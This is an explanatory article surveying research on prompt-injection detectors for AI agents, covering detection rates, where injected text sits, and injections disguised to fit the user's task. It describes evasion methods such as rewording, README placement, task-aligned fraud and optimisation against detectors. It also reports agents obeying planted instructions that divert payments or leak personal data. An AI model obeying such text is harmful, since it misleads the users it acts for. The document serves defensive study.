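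The detectors also gave very low scores to the attacks they missed, averaging roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 means a certain attack. This is partly a result of the set-up, because a detector with a threshold of 0.004 misses only attacks that score below 0.004. The low scores are still a problem for an operator who plans to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, because these attacks don't look uncertain.

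Calibration error, a standard check of a detector's confidence, can fail to reveal this. It measures the gap between a detector's scores and the actual share of attacks among inputs with those scores. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low error of 0.062 on harmful-sounding injections, but only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a useless detector that scored every input zero would have an error of about 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907.

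An LLM judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, missed 81% of the harmless-sounding injections at its fixed threshold, but a better threshold would help. Given a random injected document and a random clean one, the judge scores the injected one higher 91% of the time. ProtectAI v2 does so only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, and no threshold can make up for that.

### What plain wording costs the attacker

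Biswas also tested the trick from Willison's first objection by adding a line that told the judge the content was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same line cut the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 56% to 4%, and that of ProtectAI v2 from 68% to 19%, apparently because the line reads so much like an attack. Overt wording can therefore make an attack much easier to detect, even for classifiers that miss most of the less overt attacks.

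An attack can avoid telltale wording without becoming weaker. When Biswas ran the injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, about 41% and 43% of them worked. The attacks that the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught. On the 7B model, for example, 44% of the attacks missed by the larger Prompt Guard 2 worked, compared with 37% of those it caught, a difference within the margin of error. This is evidence that detectors don't mostly let through the weaker attacks, at least in a fixed set like this one.

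By contrast, when a program reworded 91 existing injections to sound innocuous, the share that worked fell from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%. Rewording probably left the attacker worse off against these detectors, because about 60% of the originals already got past them. If success is unrelated to detection, as the earlier result suggests, roughly 23% of the originals would both have passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked, compared with 15% after rewording. On these figures, rewording helps the attacker only when the detector would have caught more than about 60% of the originals.

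How much an attacker loses by leaving out the override probably also depends on the goal. A request to add a calendar entry can sound natural in a newsletter, so the attacker loses little. An order to send money to a stranger is harder to present as something the user would want, and a weak model may need more pushing to carry it out. The attacker may lose even less with better-trained models, since an override doesn't help if the model has learned to disregard it.

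## Does it matter where in the input the injected text sits?

If a user types "put 'buy tulips' in my calendar for Saturday", the agent should do it. If the same sentence arrives in a garden centre's newsletter, it is an injection, because the newsletter has no authority to give the agent orders. The wording alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

An injection can sit in the first line of a document, in the middle or at the end. Its position may also affect how often a model obeys it and how often a detector catches it, even though its author has the same authority wherever the text sits.

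### The same sentence with and without authority

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that draft compliance documents, compared injections appended to the prompt with injections inside the source document. Appended injections worked 73.2% of the time and embedded ones 57.0%. For attempts to override the model's instructions, the rates were 58% and 37%. The prompt's greater authority may not explain the whole gap, since appended text probably also benefits from coming last. The 57.0% is more worrying, because a source document should have no authority over the model.

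A detector that receives only the tulip sentence will be wrong in one of the two cases, whichever label it chooses. Operators usually avoid this problem by screening only tool outputs, so the surrounding software, not the detector, identifies where the text came from. The model needs that information too, and developers have tried several ways to provide it.

### Marking text by its source

The simplest way to mark untrusted text is to put delimiters around it and tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can include it in the injected text, and whatever follows then appears to be outside the delimiters.

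Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, makes the mark harder to escape. In one version, the software replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole document. In another, it encodes the entire document, and the system prompt tells the model to decode the text for information but not to follow it. The second version needs a model that can decode reliably. A warning without marking is much less effective. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) tested 1,000 documents containing variations of a simple keyword attack and found that adding instructions about prompt injection to the system prompt had almost no benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

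In StruQ (short for "structured queries"), software puts the operator's instruction and the outside data into separate sections, marks the boundaries with reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. Developers fine-tune the model on examples with instructions in both sections so that it learns to answer only those in the first. This is about as close as a language model has come to a parameterised query, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data. Attackers have got past both Spotlighting and StruQ by tailoring their text to the defence.

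Ordinary chat models have roles, such as system, user and tool, which could separate trusted from untrusted text if applications used them consistently. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long documents, using each model family's usual format. For GPT models, it put the task in the system role and the untrusted document in the user role, so the document was marked as if the user had written it. For Qwen models, it joined the task and the document into one string. Only MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, had a separate role for untrusted input.

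Some detectors also accept a label for the text's source. When Zhuowen Liu labeled AgentDojo's clean outputs "tool result" instead of "other", the share flagged by one such detector, Sheltron, fell from 28.6% to 10.6%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the same change cut false alarms from 85.6% of clean outputs to 4.4%. It did not reliably improve detection. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections when they were labeled "tool result" and 30.3% when they were labeled "other".

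### Start, middle or end

The first version of the BIPIA paper, *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), compared three insertion points on four models. Attacks worked best when the injected text came at the end. Over all positions and tasks, the attack success rate was 17.4% for GPT-4, 16.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 12.9% for Vicuna-13B and 10.5% for Vicuna-7B.

The document's position in the prompt may also matter. Across all 25 models in that paper, attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time in summarisation but 6–8% of the time in questions about emails, web pages and tables. The paper suggests this may be because the summarisation prompt ended with the document, whereas the other three ended with the user's question. If so, an application can weaken some injections by putting the user's request last.

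Those models are now several generations old, and there are few measurements on newer ones. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) held the injected text fixed and counted only cases in which the agent had read it. The first three rows of the table show their results. The other four are from LongPIBench, where the documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

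| Task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Daily office work | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Reviewing a paper | Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Screening a CV | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summarising email | Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Reviewing code | Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |

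The end position has the highest rate, or close to it, in every row, but the differences are often small. In coding, the three positions are within two percentage points of each other. Each LongPIBench rate comes from 100 documents, so the differences in the email row could be due to chance, while the rise from 53% to 85% in code review almost certainly isn't. The benchmark also changes the context along with the position. In the CVs, for instance, "start" means the education section and "end" means a footnote.

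By contrast, *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in agents, found that models accepted injections more often in the middle of a document than after it. The attacks were adaptive, and the models had a strong form of Spotlighting. On the paper's measure of model behaviour, Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accepted 58% of the injections in the middle of a document and 3% of those placed after it. GPT-5.5 accepted 8% and 4%. Perhaps a model that has been warned about foreign text recognises it more easily when it comes after the document, but the figures don't establish the cause.

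The evidence on timing is mixed too. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections worked better in the later fields of a tool's response and at earlier steps of the agent's task. In 1,440 tests, Guo and colleagues tried every order in which an agent could read four sources and found that the order made little difference.

The length of the input may matter more than the position of the injected text. Liu and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign 8B with the same attack and increasing amounts of genuine text from the same paper. The attack never succeeded when the model was given only the abstract, and succeeded 2% of the time with two more sections. With the full paper, the reported rate was 78%. That figure is odd because it equals the average over all four LongPIBench tasks, while the results for paper review alone give 100%. On either figure, the defence failed most of the time on the full paper.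 The model is small, and the researchers caution that the result might not hold for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### One field in someone else's page

Most attackers control less of the input than these experimenters did. A marketplace seller can write a product's name and description but not the page around them. The garden centre can write its newsletter, but it can't choose which emails come before and after it, or what the user asks.

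The owner of a website has the most freedom in where to place injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a web survey in which about 80% of the hosts with injections had put them in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and a browser doesn't display. This hides the text from people, but also from any agent whose browsing tool passes on only the page.

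If an attacker can inject text in only one place, the chance of success can depend on where that place is. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction with a reconnaissance goal 86% of the time when it was in a README, the file that introduces a software project, but 30% of the time in a data file and 19% in a code file. Averaged over seven goals, README and to-do files were 2.6 times as effective as code and data files. Almost all of that advantage came from two goals, reconnaissance and SQL injection. An instruction to delete files never worked in any location.

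The researchers call this the trust region effect. It plausibly occurs because a README exists to tell people what to do, so an instruction there looks normal. This should also make attacks in a README harder to detect, since a detector has to let the legitimate instructions through. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README excerpts in Zhuowen Liu's tests, but stripping the markup cut this to 5.6%, so formatting caused most of those false alarms.

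The most effective places for an injection also differ between agents. GPT-4o was most susceptible to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to those in shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tests, Gemini opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so it would usually have missed an injection there. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on an imitation networking site were in the "About" section of a profile. The attack success rate rose from 52% to 59% when the user's request directed agents to that section, and generally fell when it directed them elsewhere.

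An attack that works in one place is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, and the best place is hard to guess. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose placements for a fixed text in the tool-use tests. Its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple ranking based on how often each kind of source had worked before. An outsider sending one newsletter has no such record. Good placement also didn't make up for weak wording. Three standard attack templates failed every time against GPT-5.4, even in the positions that a trained attack program had picked for its own, more successful text.

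### What fits in a detector's window

The position of an injection within a short text has little effect on a detector's accuracy if the detector was trained on several positions. The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) was least accurate on injections in the middle, but it was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate there than at the end. By contrast, *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained each detector on injections in a single position, and performance dropped significantly on the others. Detectors trained on the middle generalised best.

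Long texts are harder to check because many detectors can process only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. The fifteen detectors in Zhuowen Liu's comparison accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and most of them cut off anything longer. An injection past the cutoff doesn't affect the score, however blatant it is, but the agent still reads it.

The alternative is to split the text into segments, score each one and keep the highest score, as Prompt Guard's documentation recommends. Suppose a tool returns a web page of 6,000 tokens, which is split into twelve segments, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. The ninth segment contains an injection and scores 0.91, and the other eleven score 0.05 each. The detector catches the attack if it uses the highest score, but would miss it if it used the average, which is 0.12.

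Now suppose the page is clean, but one segment explains how to override a printer's default settings and scores 0.62. The maximum is 0.62, and the detector flags the whole page. Every extra segment is another opportunity for this kind of mistake. If each clean segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance for a clean page is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

An agent that reads five such pages has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors on the same page are probably related, which would lower these figures somewhat. If errors are assumed to be independent, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% per segment to get back to 1% per page, and the stricter threshold would miss more attacks.

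Splitting can also cut an injection in two, leaving neither half suspicious enough to flag. Sheltron reduces this risk by using overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 768 tokens after the start of the previous one. Any instruction of up to 256 tokens therefore falls entirely within at least one window. The overlap increases the number of windows, which creates more chances of a false alarm.

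A detector that can read the whole document avoids the cuts, but the rest of the text can dilute the injection. A 40-token instruction makes up only 0.4% of a 10,000-token paper and may affect an overall score just as little. On LongPIBench's synthetic documents, PIShield, which uses a model's internal states, raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks, depending on the task. ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier missed all of them, though truncation alone could explain that result. Known-answer detection flagged every clean document, presumably because a long text can make a model fail to repeat the secret key even when there is no injection.

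Liu and colleagues then tried segments of different sizes. Smaller segments reduced misses but substantially increased false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any size.

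## Can a detector judge the intent behind an instruction?

Even a detector that reads a whole document and correctly identifies it as written by an outsider can't treat every instruction in it as an attack. Support tickets include requests to reset passwords, manuals include instructions on which button to press first, and much of an office inbox consists of requests. *RAISED* gives the example of a tool output with an instruction to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored this instruction couldn't finish the task, so the paper also counts blanket distrust of tool outputs as a failure.

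Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document can also depend on the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a given address. An agent asked to summarize the document should treat that sentence as content, but an agent told to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

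### A change of bank details

Suppose a small building firm has an agent with access to its email and bank account, and the owner asks it to pay the invoices due this week. One email, in a timber supplier's name, says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks the firm to update its records before paying the next invoice. Real suppliers send emails like this when they change banks, and fraudsters were sending them to human bookkeepers long before agents existed. The real and fraudulent emails can be identical except for the account number, which doesn't show who owns the account.

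As with the tulip sentence, a detector that sees only the text will get one of the two versions wrong. To tell them apart, it would have to know:

- whether the supplier really sent the email, or someone forged the address or broke into the supplier's mailbox
- what the owner asked for, and whether that includes changing saved payment details
- which account the firm has paid before
- the firm's own rule for such changes, which might require a phone call to a number already on file
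- what the agent is about to do, since a draft for the owner to review is less urgent than a transfer of £8,000
- who owns the new account.

The last fact matters most, and nothing in the inbox can establish it, though a bank or a phone call might.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) offers a theory of why the text is not enough. It treats injection as a breach of contextual integrity, an idea that Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain privacy. On this account, the content of a message doesn't settle whether passing it on is appropriate, because that depends on the setting's norms about the sender, the receiver, whose information it is, what type it is, and the conditions that apply. The two timber emails differ only in the sender, and the firm's phone-call rule is one of the conditions.

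The example also fits awkwardly with the definition of a prompt injection, which depends on whether an instruction is authorised, not on whether it is truthful. If the firm requires a phone call, an agent that acts on the honest email alone has followed an unauthorised instruction. If the owner told the agent to accept whatever details suppliers send, the fraudulent email is a lie sent through an authorised channel rather than a prompt injection.

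### Attacks that resemble social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argued that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or taking actions, usually with a plausible story. Some security products place a classifier between the agent and the outside world, but OpenAI says these classifiers don't usually catch fully developed attacks. For them, detecting an attack becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

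OpenAI illustrates this with an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. Its list of ordinary office tasks included a request to send an employee's personal details to a supposed compliance system, and it claimed that the assistant already had permission. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. This broad request gave the assistant a reason to follow up on whatever the emails mentioned.

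The 50% applies to one email and one request, and OpenAI doesn't publish the number of trials or a detection rate for the classifiers. It says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and it uses the argument mainly to support limits on what agents can do. The email is also easier to detect than the supplier's because it referred to the reader's assistant and claimed permission on its behalf, which few honest emails do.

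Researchers have built attacks that give a detector less to find. In *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), the injected instruction appears as the next step of the agent's task, asks only for things the agent can normally do, and describes an optional step as required. In one case, a web page tells an agent handling a travel reimbursement that it must first send a letter to an outside mailbox, although internal approval is already enough. The page supports such demands with deadlines and policies that the agent can't check. *Mind the Web* (2025) reports that instructions disguised as helpful suggestions were especially effective on open-ended tasks.

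### Checking an instruction against the user's task

A detector may not need to work out who is lying if it can tell that an instruction has nothing to do with what the user wanted. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on this idea, which compares each input with the instruction that has authority over it. For a tool output, that is the user's request. The detector labels the input as containing a misaligned instruction, an aligned instruction or no instruction, and treats only the first as an attack. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about fashion promotions on a shopping site. Advice to check the product pages for discount codes is aligned, while a request to list the expensive items on the wishlists of people nearby is misaligned.

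AlignSentinel uses the model's attention weights. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which compute separate weights between tokens. AlignSentinel pairs each token in the tool output with each token in the user's request and collects the weight between them in every head. With *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, each pair gives *L* × *H* numbers. Attention to the request tends to be weaker when the tool output contains a misaligned instruction. The simpler version averages the numbers over all pairs and classifies the result. The better version passes each pair's numbers through a small neural network before averaging, which preserves more detail.

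GPT-4o generated the data, which covers ten agents in each of eight fields, such as coding, shopping and messaging. For indirect injection, each agent has about 400 tool outputs, of which half contain misaligned instructions, a quarter aligned ones and a quarter none. The researchers trained the detector on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the better version wrongly flagged at most 1% of the harmless outputs in any field and missed at most 1% of the attacks. Averages over the eight fields for each of three models were slightly worse, with 2–3% of attacks missed. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the same test but missed 70–100% of the attacks, depending on the field.

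However, much of this success may not depend on the user's request. Jia and colleagues also trained a DeBERTa classifier on the same examples but gave it only the tool output. It made almost no errors in four of the eight fields, and missed 17% of the attacks in its two worst. A detector could therefore recognise many of the injections without seeing the user's request. One published example proposes a resale scam to someone looking for shoe coupons, and would look suspicious in almost any conversation.

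### Instructions that fit the task

The supplier's email is a harder test because what it requests is aligned with the task whether or not the request is honest. The owner asked the agent to pay invoices, which includes using the right account.

*AgentWatcher* gives an LLM judge written rules, and the same difficulty applies to them. Under these rules, an instruction is not an injection if it leads to an action the user's task requires. The judge must also treat content as benign if it comes from a source the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email don't count as injections. This should prevent many false alarms. But if the user says "read the supplier's email and pay what they ask", the rules also allow a fraudulent request sent from the supplier's hijacked account.

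Chang and colleagues tested attacks that fit the task better. They took 40 office cases from AgentDojo and used a language model to rewrite each injection so that it concerned the same subject as the user's request. The new injections changed a detail of an expected action, such as its recipient, instead of adding an action, and took effect only under a stated condition. Chang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no other defence, followed none of the original injections and 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. Three of the rewritten injections succeeded against a DeBERTa detector, and three against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text. Eight succeeded against MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's task visible and with it masked. These numbers are too small to rank the defences. The rewriting also changed several properties at once,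 so the better fit with the task may explain only part of the increase.

An attacker can also leave the task in place and change only the answer. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, generated injections designed to produce a result that is close to the correct one but wrong or harmful. When a user sets up a recurring payment of 50, one injection raises the amount to 51 and another moves the date by a day. The table gives the share of question-answering, summarising and coding tasks in which at least one of three attempts worked. The unrelated goals include advertisements and phishing links.

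| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

Some of these successes would do little damage, such as an answer that names only one of two hormones. The models also ran with reasoning turned off or set low. Even so, the gap suggests that the models resist injections partly by noticing when an injection departs from the task. A detector that relies on the same cue may have the same weakness, but this is a guess because Gong and colleagues tested only models.

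In the extreme case, the planted text contains no instruction. *PIArena* inserted false information into documents that a model used to answer factual questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time, both without a defence and with PIGuard. On the same questions, PIGuard cut the success rate of explicit injected instructions from 49% to 21%. AttentionTracker stopped almost all the false answers, but it also blocked the clean documents. A false statement isn't a prompt injection under the definition used here, so letting one through is hardly a failure of an injection detector. But if the timber supplier's email contained only a single statement about where the supplier banks, the money would still go to the fraudster.

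### What more context can settle

An operator can give a detector the user's request, the sender's verified identity and the agent's proposed action along with the text. Each would expose some attacks that a detector would miss from the text alone.

Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a company's planned stock market flotation, which may be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if a stranger did. Checking the sender would also expose a fraudster who writes from an address resembling the timber supplier's, but not one who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. Chang and colleagues also warn that trusting a source doesn't mean every instruction in it is authorised.

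How much the user's request helps depends on how specific it is. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses an agent that installs software after reading an online thread. If the user says what the package should do, the agent can check the thread's suggestion against that description. But if the user asks for "the Python package discussed in this thread", the agent has nothing to check the name against, because the thread is its only source. Everyday requests are often like this. In one sample request from *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), the user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a named file, so the payee presumably comes from the file.

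*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI recommends giving agents specific instructions, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence them. The reported attack on ChatGPT fits this advice, since the user's request was very broad. But if users have to type in every account number, they do much of the agent's work themselves.

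A check on the proposed action can pass the decision to the user. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) describes IntentGuard, which extracts the instructions the model intends to follow, then searches the input for similar text to find where each one came from. If the source is untrusted, the system either masks the text and runs the model again, or asks the user to confirm. IntentGuard should stop at both versions of the supplier's email, because it judges where the instruction came from and not whether it is honest. Stopping is still useful, because the owner can phone the supplier. The drawback is that the user has to answer a question whenever a legitimate task depends on outside instructions.

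There is less direct evidence that context improves detection than the argument might suggest. AlignSentinel's lead over the text-only classifier is some support, but the two detectors also work in different ways, so access to the user's request may not explain the difference. When Zhuowen Liu told Sheltron that its input was a tool result, false alarms fell sharply but detection did not reliably improve. Liu also tested judges that received the user's request, but on standard attacks that were not written to fit it. A better test would run one detector on the same inputs with and without the request, and include fraudulent instructions that fit the task.

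### What hiding the intent costs the attacker

An attack that fits the task can escape the user's notice as well as the detector's. The building firm's owner sees that the agent has paid the invoice, and may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier complains. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) measures such concealment with a covert success rate, which counts successful injections that leave no trace in the agent's final response. It finds that concealment depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the injection.

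A public competition similarly counted an attack as successful only if it caused the harmful action and left no clue in the response. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results show that concealed attacks can work, but not how many more would have worked if the attackers hadn't needed to hide them.

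Hiding the intent probably makes an attack less reliable. A model may read a mild suggestion as information and do nothing. The attacker also has to guess the task, since the supplier's email achieves nothing if the firm has no invoice to pay. And some goals are hard to fit into any task without scaling them down, as with the recurring payment that rises from 50 to 51.

Researchers have partly measured how much less often injections work when they are changed to evade a detector. Biswas's reworded injections worked less often than the originals, but he had changed how dangerous they sounded, not how well they fitted the task. Jia and colleagues used a program to optimise injections against AlignSentinel and the model at once. The share that the detector missed rose from 0% to between 5% and 8%, while the share that worked on the undefended models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. An attack has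 to evade the detector and work on the model, so at most 8% could have succeeded. The program ran for only 50 steps per injection, and a longer search might have done better.

*AttackEval* (2026) suggests the opposite. It scored attacks for stealth, meaning how natural they looked, and compared the scores with the attacks' success. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the correlation was weak against simple filters (about 0.21) and strong against defences that try to judge intent (about 0.71). Natural-looking attacks therefore did better overall against the second group, even if looking natural made them less forceful. But a correlation across different attacks doesn't show what happens when an attacker disguises one particular goal. Gong and colleagues don't answer that question either. Their injections succeeded more often partly because they asked for different things, and they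 don't claim that staying close to the task would help an attacker who wants one fixed outcome, such as a payment to a particular account.

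## How well do detectors catch attacks that were not designed against them?

Disguising an attack takes effort, and many attackers will just send text that has worked elsewhere. The best detectors catch most of these static attacks with few false alarms, but usually only when the inputs resemble their training data. A single detector's detection rate can range from nearly 100% on one benchmark to nearly zero on another.

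### Replaying an agent's tool calls

The most detailed evidence comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On*, in which Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on the kind of text an agent reads. Most detector benchmarks consist of prompts and documents, but an agent's detector mostly screens records, lists and confirmation messages. To collect examples of these that could not contain an injection, Liu used the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each user request. A script ran the calls for the 97 requests, with no attack and no language model, and recorded the 339 outputs.

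Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks wherever the environment allows them and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run. Liu had first tried searching for the attack's text, but AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as clean.

The same method gave 1,533 clean outputs from τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace. The third test set was BIPIA's emails, tables and code. On each set, Liu chose a threshold at which the detector flagged 1% of the clean inputs, then counted the attacks it caught.

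### The same detectors on three benchmarks

The table shows results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The second column gives false alarms at each detector's default threshold, and the other three give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
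| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

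Anyone who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, but at this setting it catches almost none of AgentDojo's attacks. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of them but also flags 20.0% of the clean outputs in the same test. Some clean outputs, such as the message about an updated password, score as high as any attack, so a threshold strict enough to let them through also lets through almost all the attacks.

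Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank every pair of detectors in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if the two cases are equally common. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 detectors, these two benchmarks ranked about 53 in the same order and about 52 in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, although a test with so few detectors could easily miss a moderate relationship.

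False alarms were more consistent. Detectors' rankings by false-positive rate had a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so an operator can get some indication of a detector's false alarms on one agent from its results on another. The rates ranged from 0% to over 90%, with the highest from JasperLS, a 2023 classifier, on τ-bench. If one flag is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks and ProtectAI v2 69.1%, while Horizon-Labs would have blocked none. Tests on ordinary prose don't predict false-positive rates on agents. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of READMEs, emails and web pages, but less than 1% of the tool outputs on either agent benchmark.

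The AgentDojo detection rates depend on very few clean outputs. The main test has 585, but these appear to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. A 1% false-positive rate allows only five flags, so if the outputs are repeated, a detector could flag only one distinct output and its copies. One or two unusual outputs could therefore decide a detector's result. Liu gives a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% for the Llama judge and attributes the width to a few clean outputs with high scores. PIGuard's poor result seems more reliable, because it caught only 7.9% of attacks in a second test with five other attack templates.

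### What the detectors had seen in training

Liu searched PIGuard's public training data for material from the benchmarks and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half. The 95.1% comes from test-half attacks only, so PIGuard didn't achieve it by memorising them. Including the training half raises the figure only to 97.9%. PIGuard more likely learned what a BIPIA document looks like with an instruction inserted. It had also seen 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, which may have helped keep its false alarms low.

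PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put these attacks into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks allow only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it.

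Horizon-Labs, by contrast, did well on attacks it had apparently never seen. Liu searched the five public datasets of planted instructions in its training set and found no exact copies of attacks from any of the benchmarks. The training set did contain inputs in the same form as those in AgentDojo and τ-bench, structured tool outputs with instructions planted in them.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This is plausible, but only two developers published enough data to check it, and some of the other results don't fit it as well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. The larger Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69.4%. Liu suggests that Prismor did well on AgentDojo because the attack templates there openly address the model, much like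 direct injections. This may also explain Prompt Guard 2's result.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, an ICLR workshop paper, Fomin (2026) examined the effect of training data in a more controlled way. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the activations the prompts produced in Llama-3.1-8B. About half the prompts were malicious, including jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier scored a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.996).

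Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. It also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, but the one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

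One possible cause of the gap is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier can label every prompt in these datasets correctly by recognising the dataset, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin showed this was feasible by training another classifier, which identified a prompt's source dataset from its activations 89.1% of the time. But removing the features that seemed most dataset-specific hardly changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

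Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, report an even larger drop. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to label inputs as attacks or benign. It was 97.3% accurate on their own test set but caught only 25–47% of the attacks on three other benchmarks.

### Which attacks get through

BIPIA groups its attacks by goal. The hardest to detect are instructions to do something harmless and unrelated to the user's task, like the garden centre's tulip line. PIGuard caught 93% of these at a 1% false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. This agrees with Biswas's finding that detectors often miss instructions that don't sound dangerous.

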